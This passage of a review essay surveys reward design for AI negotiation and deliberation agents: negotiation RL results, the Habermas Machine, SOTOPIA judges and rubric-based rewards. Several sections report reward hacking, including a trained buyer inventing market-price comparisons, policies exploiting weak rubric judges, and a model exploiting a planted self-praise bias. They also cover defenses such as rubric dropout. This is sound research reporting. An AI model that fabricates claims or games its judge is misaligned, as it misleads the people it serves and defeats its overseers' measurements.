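$$r = \frac{g(z) - g(0)}{g(1) - g(0)}, \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5(x - m)}}$$

Here $z$ is the side's points as a fraction of the maximum. If Ruth gets only the hats, worth 6 points, her assistant earns 0.35. In a scenario with a reference point of 0.5, the same 6 points would earn 0.64.

This still does not reward fairness, because the reward rises with Ruth's points all the way to 10 and Tomas's points affect it only through the reference. But the curve flattens as Ruth's points increase, so an assistant has less reason to risk a good deal for the last few points. With a reference of 0.5, going from 5 points to 7 adds 0.27 to the reward, while going from 8 to 10 adds only 0.13.

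### What the training changed

Hua and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model in each domain, using PPO with a critic. The average score rose from 0.389 to 0.619, about level with GPT-4.1 (0.625) and GPT-5.2 (0.613) and below GPT-5.5 (0.708).

| Domain | Before training | After training | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.559 |
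| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.746 |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.985 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.702 |

Two thirds of the total gain came from the two price domains. Calendar contributed about a sixth. The three multi-issue domains, where the parties can create value by trading one thing for another, together contributed about another sixth.

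The rule scores each deal exactly, but the scores are less informative about the model. GPT-4.1 got 0.804 in this version of Marketplace and close to zero in Microsoft's. Both versions score deals by the same rule, so the gap must come from other parts of the set-up, such as the opponent and the instructions.

In the price domains, the model also needed to learn from demonstrations before reinforcement learning could work. Before training, the Craigslist buyer opened below its own target price in 3 per cent of games and mentioned the target in 52.7 per cent of its messages. Reinforcement learning alone made no progress, because the model almost never opened low and so was almost never rewarded for it. Hua and colleagues first trained it to copy demonstrations, which raised the share of low openings to 71 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 78 per cent and slowed the buyer's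 later concessions.

The copying stage also raised the share of messages that refer to market prices or comparable goods from 3.7 to 29.6 per cent. The game supplies no such information, so the model was making some of these references up. Hua and colleagues call this a limitation. The reward depends only on the final price, so a false comparison that lowers the price earns the same reward as a true one.

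After training, the model booked a meeting in 74 per cent of Calendar games, down from 92. The "before" figures come from the Marketplace copy, which Hua and colleagues used as a stand-in. The share of games that ended in the user's favourite slot rose from 16 to 38 per cent, and the share that scored zero fell from 63 to 35. If the zeros include every failure to book, as the reward implies, then meetings at the worst possible time fell from 55 to 9 per cent of games, while games with no meeting rose from 8 to 26 per cent. Whether users are better off depends on how much they need the meeting.

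### Gains that followed the structure of the game

Hua and colleagues then tested each trained copy in all six domains. The table shows the change in score relative to the untrained model, with training domains in rows and test domains in columns.

| Trained on | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Job Interview | Craigslist | Marketplace | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | +0.07 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.07 |
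| CaSiNo | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Job Interview | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.12 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| Craigslist | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 | +0.27 | +0.32 | −0.04 |
| Marketplace | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.11 | +0.18 | +0.66 | −0.03 |
| Calendar | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.00 | +0.24 |

Training on one haggling game improved performance on the other haggling game and almost nowhere else. Training on either of the two games of dividing objects slightly improved performance on the other. Training on Job Interview, which has the widest range of issues, slightly improved performance in four of the other five domains. Training on Calendar considerably worsened performance on Craigslist and Job Interview.

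The largest figure off the diagonal, the 0.32 that Craigslist training added to Marketplace, says less about reinforcement learning than it seems to. A copy that had only imitated Craigslist demonstrations already scored 0.444 in Marketplace, against 0.174 for the untrained model and 0.491 for the fully trained one. Most of the transfer therefore came from the demonstrations. (How far skills travel from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones is a separate question, since a program scored all six of these.)

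Hua and colleagues trained one model for all six domains by running reinforcement learning on one domain after another, in an order based on the transfer results. Calendar came first, so that later training could repair the harm, and Craigslist came just before Marketplace. The combined model averaged 0.627, against 0.584 for a random order and 0.562 for an order designed to be bad. It scored 0.742 on Calendar, against 0.540 for the copy trained on Calendar alone. However, the tests used only ten scenarios per domain, and Hua and colleagues describe only one random order, so part of the difference could be luck.

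They also tried to train theory of mind, the ability to model what another party wants and will do. The model had to write down its guess at the other side's preferences, act, and then predict the reply. Asking an untrained model to do this lowered its average score over four domains from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it to copy GPT-5.2's moves gave 0.500 without the guesses and predictions, and 0.546 with them. A program could grade the guesses because the preferences were invented. Trained models that predicted the next move more accurately tended to get better deals, but those that guessed preferences more accurately did not. Even the untrained model guessed preferences correctly 62 per cent of the time, so it seems to have been able to identify roughly what its opponents wanted but not to predict how they would respond to a given offer.

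### A buyer trained on price alone

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy products from a second copy of the same model. The seller did not learn, and the simulator blocked any sale below its cost. For a deal at price $P$ the buyer earned

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

where $B$ is the buyer's budget and $C$ the seller's cost, with the result limited to the range from −1 to 1. Ending without a deal earned 0. An offer above the budget, or a badly formatted message, ended the game with −1. If the seller's cost is higher than the budget, every possible sale earns a negative reward and the best move is to walk away.

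One test product was a cologne with a list price of $70 and a cost of $23.24, and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained buyer offered $50, then its whole budget, and scored 0. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, and bought the cologne at $30, which scored (56 − 30)/(56 − 23.24) = 0.79.

Training used GRPO on 64 products at a time, with eight attempts at each, and the buyer's behaviour went through four phases in 60 updates. For the first dozen updates, the buyer lowered its opening offers and earned more. Between updates 12 and 20, its offers were so low that the seller kept refusing, deals became their rarest in the run, and the average reward stalled. The buyer then opened a little higher until about update 30, and the deals came back. After that its opening offers fell again, but about 90 per cent of negotiations still ended in a deal.

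Liu and colleagues interpret the last phase as the emergence of sophisticated persuasion, but the buyer may simply have learned how far this particular seller drops its price after a very low opening offer. This simpler reading fits the transcript at least as well. After the buyer offered $10 for the cologne, which was listed at $70 and cost the seller $23.24, the seller said it could not go below $30. The study does not separate the effect of the messages' wording from the effect of the offers they carried.

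The tests on other sellers are evidence against the narrowest version of that reading. On products kept out of training, the trained buyer earned 0.766 with the seller from its training, compared with 0.402 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. With a GPT-5.4 seller, which was not part of its training, it earned 0.408, compared with 0.182 for the GPT-5.4 buyer. But it closed only 75.0 per cent of its deals with that seller, while the GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91.4 per cent.

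Liu and colleagues also instructed the seller to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse nearly everything. The trained buyer earned 0.695, 0.499 and 0.117 against these sellers, more than any other model tested. (The paper gives two figures for GPT-5.4 against the insulting seller, 0.126 and 0.227, both lower than the trained buyer's.) These sellers were the training seller with an extra paragraph of instructions, so they test resistance to pressure more than adaptation to an unfamiliar seller. The paper describes the softer prices that other models gave the begging seller as "artificial empathy", and the reward gives no weight to a plea even if it is sincere.

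### A larger share or a larger total

In a price corridor, the buyer's and seller's rewards for any deal add up to 1. Deals at 90 and 110 both split the same surplus of 40, so training either side teaches it to take a larger share. Rewarding the pair jointly would not help much, because every deal in the corridor would earn 1 and every failure 0, and the model would learn only to close deals. Calendar has nearly the same structure because Microsoft gives the other party the inverse of the user's ratings, so there is little to gain from finding a slot that suits both.

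The total can shrink, though. With the GPT-5.4 seller, Liu and colleagues' buyer won a larger share partly by accepting more failures, each of which wasted a deal that would have helped both sides. Some waste is unavoidable when a buyer and a seller have private limits that may or may not overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary scheme can then secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. But a tough bargainer need not lose deals. In Bergemann and colleagues' 15,000 negotiations among five models, o3, an older OpenAI model, took the largest share in both roles and closed the most deals, 98.0 per cent as buyer and 95.6 per cent as seller. When no mutually good price existed, however, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5 per cent of cases.

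Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models to copy a stronger model's negotiations, which roughly doubled the share the small models captured but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored the deal rate but reduced the share somewhat. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. Liu and colleagues' reward does distinguish them, giving 0 for walking away and a negative score for overpaying.

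When a negotiation covers several issues, the choice of reward affects which deal the system is trained to reach. In the division of the book, hats and balls, rewarding the total points and using the Nash rule both favour giving Ruth only the hats. Rewarding the worse-off side's points favours giving her one ball as well. Rewarding Ruth's points alone favours the best deal for her that Tomas can be persuaded to accept. This reward can still create joint value, because Ruth loses least by winning Tomas over with the book, which she hardly wants. But Hua and colleagues report only the trained side's scores, so their results do not show whether opponents gained or lost.

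In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) compared one-sided and joint rewards in the game Deal or No Deal. A player's reward was $X + \lambda Y$, its own points plus $\lambda$ times its partner's. The reward counts only the player's own points when $\lambda$ is 0 and the pair's total when $\lambda$ is 1, and the game is zero-sum when $\lambda$ is −1. GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself in each of ten rounds, and after each round they fine-tuned it on the dialogues that had scored above average. After training, 46.0 per cent of one-sided games and 89.6 per cent of joint games ended in an efficient deal. Among games that ended in agreement, the figures were 48 and 98 per cent.

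The advantage disappeared with human partners. The jointly rewarded model reached an efficient deal in 38.0 per cent of its games with people, and the one-sided model in 49.0 per cent. Dialogues under the joint reward had grown long, with models often stating exactly what each item was worth to them, and some people did not read to the end. Liao and colleagues also found that nearly all the improvement came from following the rules and reaching agreement, with little sign of better bargaining. The disclosure probably matters more than the percentages, which are dated because GPT-3.5 is far behind current models. A joint reward encourages a model to reveal what its user wants, which badly hurts the user when the opponent is trained to take as much as it can.

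A developer could set how much the other side counts by choosing a $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, but Liao and colleagues did not try such values. In the example, Ruth's assistant would do best to keep everything when $\lambda$ is below 0.25, give up the book when it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and give up both the book and the balls when it is above 0.5. Someone would have to choose $\lambda$, and Ruth and Tomas would probably choose differently.

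Rewarding each agent only for its own share can also produce fair splits, even though fairness is not part of the reward. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained agents in this way to form teams and split a prize. The splits came close to the Shapley value, which gives each player a share based on how often that player's arrival turns a losing team into a winning one. For example, if three players have weights of 49, 49 and 2 and a team needs 50, any two of them can win. Each player is therefore decisive in a third of the possible orders of arrival, and its Shapley value is a third of the prize. All the agents in these games were learning and could look for other partners, whereas Liu and colleagues' seller had one buyer and did not learn.

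One argument for scoring an AI delegate only on its own side's result is that it represents that side. Microsoft compares such a delegate to a lawyer, an estate agent or a financial adviser, who owes the client care, loyalty and confidentiality. If Tomas's assistant is as good as Ruth's, each can look after its own side and neither has to decide what is fair. Ruth may also never have agreed to an assistant that weighs Tomas's wishes against hers. The argument is weaker when the other party has no comparable help or the two will deal with each other again. Microsoft concedes that pushing a senior executive too hard over a meeting time may damage a valuable relationship, and that compromise is sometimes the right result.

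Human delegates also work under limits that these rewards leave out. Professional rules in the United States generally forbid lawyers to lie to the other side about material facts, though they tolerate bluffing about how much a client would accept. By that standard, the cologne buyer's claim that it could go no higher than $30, with $26 of its budget left, is ordinary haggling, but the Craigslist buyer's invented market prices are not. A designer could penalise the invented prices, since the game supplies no market data and any specific figure is false. But detecting such claims requires reading the conversation, and the price formula was attractive because it avoided that step.

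## People's ratings, model judges and rubrics as rewards

Somebody has to read the conversation, or ask the people in it, to catch an invented market price or find out whether both sides felt fairly treated. People are the best authority on their own satisfaction, but collecting their ratings is slow. The cologne buyer's training took 60 updates of 512 negotiations each, about 30,000 conversations, and few developers could pay people to rate that many. Developers therefore collect fewer human ratings and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rest.

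The verdicts usually come as comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two texts than to put a number on one. The reward model gives each text a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores until the formula

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

fits the choices people made. If text A leads by 1, people should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by 2, about 88 per cent.

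### Asking the parties

The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to learn from the judgments of everyone involved. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes the system, which writes a statement that people who disagree about a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, might all endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

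About five people each write a short opinion in private, and a language model drafts 16 statements from these opinions. A reward model uses each person's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each draft. The system turns each person's predicted scores into a ranking, combines the rankings by a voting rule and keeps the winning draft. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the system produces four winners in this way, then the people rank those four and the same voting rule combines their rankings. They write criticisms of the top statement, the system uses these to draft again, and the group votes again.

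The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs. A statement that beats each of the others by a majority wins. When majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of majorities, treating each chain as only as strong as its smallest majority. Near-identical statements don't split the vote, which is useful when one model has written them all.

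Rankings don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose three people would score statement A at 6 out of 7 and statement B at 5, while the other two would score A at 1 and B at 7. B has the higher average, 5.8 against 4.0, but A wins the ranked vote by three to two. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, defend rankings because averages assume that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's and may reward people who exaggerate, as Tomas did by rating every slot except 16:00 at zero. But with rankings, the two people who detest A count for no more than two people who mildly dislike it. An earlier version of the system instead used welfare functions, which ranged from weighting everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied person, so someone still has to choose which method to use.

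People's rankings trained the reward model, and the drafting model learned by imitating statements that people had rated highly, without reinforcement learning. The reward model only picked among drafts, which is much less likely to exploit its mistakes than training against it would be. Picking the best of 16 drafts can exploit an error only if one of them happens to trigger it, whereas hundreds of training updates can teach a model to exploit it every time. When Tessler and Bakker's team removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement.

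The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. These groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were not professionals and wrote shorter statements, but the machine's statements still received more endorsement after a correction for length.

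Deliberation also changed people's minds. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, and this gap widened by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. It seemed to rise in the rounds that the human mediators won, so private mediation in general may have caused the increase, rather than this particular mediator.

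A system could maximise endorsement by writing for the majority. To test for this, the researchers converted the opinions and statements into numerical vectors and estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the statements. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues for guarantees that hold in every deliberation, because the average can be fair even if the minority is ignored in some groups.

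Endorsement has other weaknesses as a measure of quality. The machine does not check facts, so an ill-informed group can endorse an ill-informed statement. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements. Ruth and Tomas would both fully endorse "We should meet at a time that suits everyone", but it would not give them a time to meet. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays a more basic objection from the critic Volpe, that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. In his theory, consensus is closer to a precondition for the right kind of discussion. Participants can also write to influence the machine rather than to inform it, and Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studies how such text can redirect an AI-written consensus.

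Some later work also removes people from the voting. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform of the same name, where each user's agent interviews the user, keeps notes, and then writes opinions and ranks statements while the user is away. The user can correct all of this afterwards. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic, with an average cosine similarity of 0.745 against 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the comparison does not isolate the cause, but the most likely one is that the model fills gaps in the notes with its own views. If so, a reward built from such votes would partly measure agreement with the model.

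Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of writing the group's statement across ten deliberations. No method was best at both representing the agents' opinions and giving a policymaker something to act on.

### Scoring a social conversation

Many developers have a model judge grade the transcript instead of asking the parties. The standard test bed is SOTOPIA, which Zhou, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024. Two agents play characters with private goals, for example two friends with one blanket on a cold camping trip, and a model judge grades each character on seven dimensions.

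| Dimension | Range | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | Whether the character got what it wanted |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character learned anything new and important |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it let slip something it meant to hide |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the two get on better or worse afterwards |
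| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws |
| Material benefit | −5 to 5 | Gains or losses of money and goods |

The seven scores cover much of what the price formulas leave out. An assistant that gets Ruth 11:00 by lying could score well on goal and badly on social rules. But the designers still had to choose the scores' ranges, and averaging the seven scores lets a gain on one offset a loss on another.

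Sotopia-RL (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) turns the judge's verdict into a reward for each message. After a conversation ends, a model judge scores it on goal, relationship and knowledge, and rates how much each message contributed to each score. Roughly, a message's reward on a dimension is the final score multiplied by its rated contribution. If Ruth's assistant ends with a goal score of 8, the message that secured 11:00 might be rated 0.9 and get a reward of 7.2, while the careless mention of 16:00 is rated 0.1 and gets 0.8. Plain GRPO would give both messages the same reward. A smaller reward model learns to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy one message at a time.

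The trained model averaged 8.31 out of 10 for goal completion on the full set of SOTOPIA scenarios and 7.17 on a harder subset, ahead of earlier training methods. Rewarding each message worked better than giving one reward per conversation, and rewarding three dimensions worked better than rewarding goal completion alone. The ratings of each message's contribution are guesses, because the judge has only one conversation to go on and no version of it without the message being rated.

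*ProMediConv* (2026) applies a simpler scheme to legal disputes. A small planning model chooses the mediator's strategy at each turn, and a separate model puts it into words. A judge then answers a multiple-choice question about the state of the mediation. The system converts the answer into a number and averages over several samples to reduce noise. This number tracks how close the case is to completion, so, like the calendar check, it favours reaching a settlement over reaching a good one.

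Training on a model judge's scores can make those scores less reliable. In the original SOTOPIA work, GPT-4's ratings tracked human ratings best on goals, material benefit and relationships. SOTOPIA-π (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations that a model judge had rated highly. The judge rated the trained model as highly as GPT-4 on goal completion, but human raters rated it much lower. Selecting conversations by a judge's ratings also selects for the judge's mistakes, so a judge that was fair to the original model will tend to overrate the trained one.

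### Breaking the verdict into criteria

A rubric replaces one overall impression with a list of weighted criteria, which the judge marks as met or not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the company Scale AI, give the usual reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

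where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and avoiding a fault earns credit. A rubric for Ruth's assistant might read as follows.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Proposes one of Ruth's two best slots | 3 |
| Asks about Tomas's constraints | 2 |
| Confirms the agreed time in its last message | 2 |
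| Invents a commitment that Ruth does not have | −3 |

An assistant that proposes 11:00 and confirms it, but never asks about Tomas, earns (3 + 2 + 3)/10 = 0.8. If it also invents a dentist's appointment to rule out 16:00, it earns 0.5.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and science questions. Compared with training on a judge's single overall rating, their best version achieved relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench gain may partly reflect skill at satisfying rubrics, since that test also uses them. This is a less likely explanation for the GPQA-Diamond gain, because multiple-choice answers are checked against a key. Rubrics helped small judges in particular,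 presumably because checking one requirement is easier than weighing a whole answer.

### How a policy learns to please the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the improvement under a rubric is real. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and weak model, in one pair of runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one, in the other. They compared both judges on sample answers with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that was not used in training. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of the medical criteria and 76 per cent of the science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92 per cent of both.

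Every 25 updates, they listed the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and asked what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\, N J}{\sum w\, N}$$

Here $N$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The rate probably understates the problem, because $J$ is 0 if even one panel member accepts the criterion.

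| Judge in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

Most of the model's apparent improvement late in training under the weak judge was not real. Its reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, its score peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, whereas the model trained under the strong judge was still improving at the end. Policies two and four times as large, trained under the weak judge on medicine, showed the same rise.

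The 53,447 wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often. All three kinds would be easy to provoke in a negotiation. For example, a judge could count "I hear that mornings are tricky" as asking about Tomas's constraints, though it isn't a question.

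A better judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained under the strong judge with the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness.

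The likely cause is that people can list the facts a good answer should mention far more easily than all the ways an answer can mislead. About 90 per cent of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and under 9 per cent to things it should avoid or get right. So the model learned to write long answers that mentioned everything, and the number of false statements grew with the length. HealthBench scores did not reveal this, perhaps because three quarters of the benchmark's weight also goes to things an answer should contain.

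The size of these effects is uncertain. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up once, their explanation rests on correlations, and no person checked whether the rubric-free verdicts were right. The panel may simply be biased against long answers.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that training itself exploits a judge's quirks, because the researchers planted the quirks themselves. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as particular words, blessings, a fixed layout or praise of itself. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged. A 4-billion-parameter model began exploiting the bonus in six of eight settings, between updates 68 and 478. Ordinary rubric training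 raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The model learned to exploit a judge's bias toward a feature sooner when that feature already tended to appear in good answers, because rewarding those answers also reinforced the feature. Friendly wording tends to appear in good negotiation answers, so if a judge overrates warmth even slightly, a policy will probably learn to exploit this early.

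### Making rubrics harder to exploit

Scale AI responded to its own finding with *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns no reward on the steps when that criterion is missing. All attempts at the same question must be scored with the same reduced rubric, because GRPO compares them with each other. Testing still uses the full rubric.

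They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade the same policies every 20 steps on separate benchmarks. When no grading criteria were dropped, the 8-billion-parameter model's science score from the stronger judge peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points, while the training judge's score kept rising. With about half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's score fell by 16.4 points. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, dropping criteria raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria worked best, and dropping 60 per cent did slightly worse than dropping none.

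So dropout slows the decline without preventing it. It also barely changes the best score a run reaches, which for the largest model rose from 31.2 to 31.5 in medicine and from 67.5 to 69.8 in science. A developer who could stop each run at its peak would gain little from dropout, but finding the peak takes a better judge than the one used in training, or a substitute. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a substitute that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt and measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score.

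Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens dropout. If three criteria all require a polite tone and each has an even chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block, so that all three would be removed half the time. This improved results further in both subjects and at every model size.

The alternative is to repair the rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write a bad answer that met every criterion, a separate judge confirm that it was bad, and another model revise the rubric to catch it. They repeated this for up to seven rounds. One rubric asked only for the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until a repair added the missing check. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1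 per cent of the time, against 74.0 for the best other method and 70.1 for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Training with the repaired rubrics produced the best model in 13 of 15 comparisons.

### How well judges match people

All these remedies, and the measurements that justify them, rely on a stronger model to judge what is actually good. This is reasonable for single criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with human graders in medicine and science, which is about the level of agreement between human graders on comparable benchmarks.

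Overall verdicts are less reliable, since the same panel reversed its preference between the two medical models when it judged without the rubric. A larger model is also not always a better judge of what people want. Tessler and Bakker's team compared the Habermas Machine's reward model with a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, and the reward model did better. Tessler and Evans's team attributed this mainly to the reward model's training on people's own preferences.

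Both models are now old, and a current one might close the gap without special training. For negotiated agreements, though, the equivalent data would be judgments from people who have lived with an agreement for a while, which take months to collect.

### What the transcript leaves out

Suppose Tomas accepts 11:00 and promises to send Ruth his figures by the Friday before. The transcript is the same whether or not he sends them, so any judge that reads it, however capable, has to give both cases the same score. SOTOPIA's relationship score has this limit too, since it is based on how the two characters seem to feel when the conversation ends.

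A judge can at best estimate the chance that Tomas will keep his word, as a predictor trained on past settlements would. In past conversations, agreements that clearly stated who does what by when may well have been more likely to last. But a policy rewarded for such statements will produce them in every conversation, even with partners who don't intend to deliver, and they will then no longer help the judge predict whether an agreement will last.

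Rubric dropout does not help with this, because every criterion, kept or removed, applies to the same transcript. Searching for bad answers in advance does not help either, since a deal that will collapse in a month may have no visible fault for the second judge to confirm. Debate, in which two models argue over the transcript, can draw attention to details in the transcript but cannot add information that is missing from it.

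The parties are better placed, because a developer can ask them again later. A month later, for example, it could ask Ruth whether the figures came and whether she would let the same assistant deal with Tomas again. The Habermas Machine's participants gave their last ratings at the end of the session, and Tessler and Evans's team leave open whether people keep accepting what they endorsed and carry it out.

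## Whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones

A developer can ask one user a month later whether a colleague sent his figures, but cannot do this for 30,000 conversations. The alternative is to train the model on tasks that a program can check and hope that it also improves at uncheckable ones. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Toner expected the pace of AI progress to depend largely on how far such gains carry over to other tasks, and on how many subjects beyond maths and coding allow automatic grading.

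A spillover can be anything from a slight improvement to full mastery, so it helps to put a number on it. Suppose a program can check task A but not task B. Call the following ratio the carry-over share:

$$T = \frac{S_A - S_0}{S_B - S_0}$$

Here $S_0$ is the model's score on task B before training, $S_A$ is its score on B after training on A, and $S_B$ is its score on B after training on B. A share of 0 means nothing carried over, and 1 means training on A worked as well as training on B.

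Three things might carry over. General reasoning would help Ruth's assistant keep track of eight constraints at once. A specific social skill would help it infer that Tomas hasn't heard that the 9:00 room is closed. A disposition such as honesty or persistence would determine whether it tells Ruth that it forgot to ask for 11:00 or claims that Tomas refused. Evidence that one carries over is only weak evidence that the others do.

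### From maths to conversation

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far maths training improves ordinary conversation. Earlier comparisons had changed the prompts and the reward together, so nobody could tell which mattered. Yin and colleagues used PPO with a critic and 15 passes over 5,000 prompts in every run, and varied only where the prompts came from and what scored the replies.

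The prompts were competition maths problems, web questions with known answers (mostly in science), or open-ended chat requests, such as one for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong. Of the chat requests, 4.4 per cent concerned maths. A program checked the maths answers against a key, and a small model did the same for the web questions. The alternative was a reward model that scored the whole reply without a key. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model. MATH500 tests maths and HumanEval tests coding. The last two columns are win rates against replies from older GPT-4 models, judged by another language model.

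| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Answer key | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
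| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The trained models score similarly on maths and code but differ widely on conversation. Chat training nearly matched maths training on MATH500 and trailed slightly on the hardest competition problems (11.7 against 14.3 per cent). Replacing the answer key with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were maths problems and 12.7 when they were web questions, probably because replies to a competition problem differ little except in the answer. The comparison omits chat requests scored by an answer key, because no such key exists.

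More checkable data did not obviously help. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Maths training after chat training lowered the score from 61.2 to 52.2.

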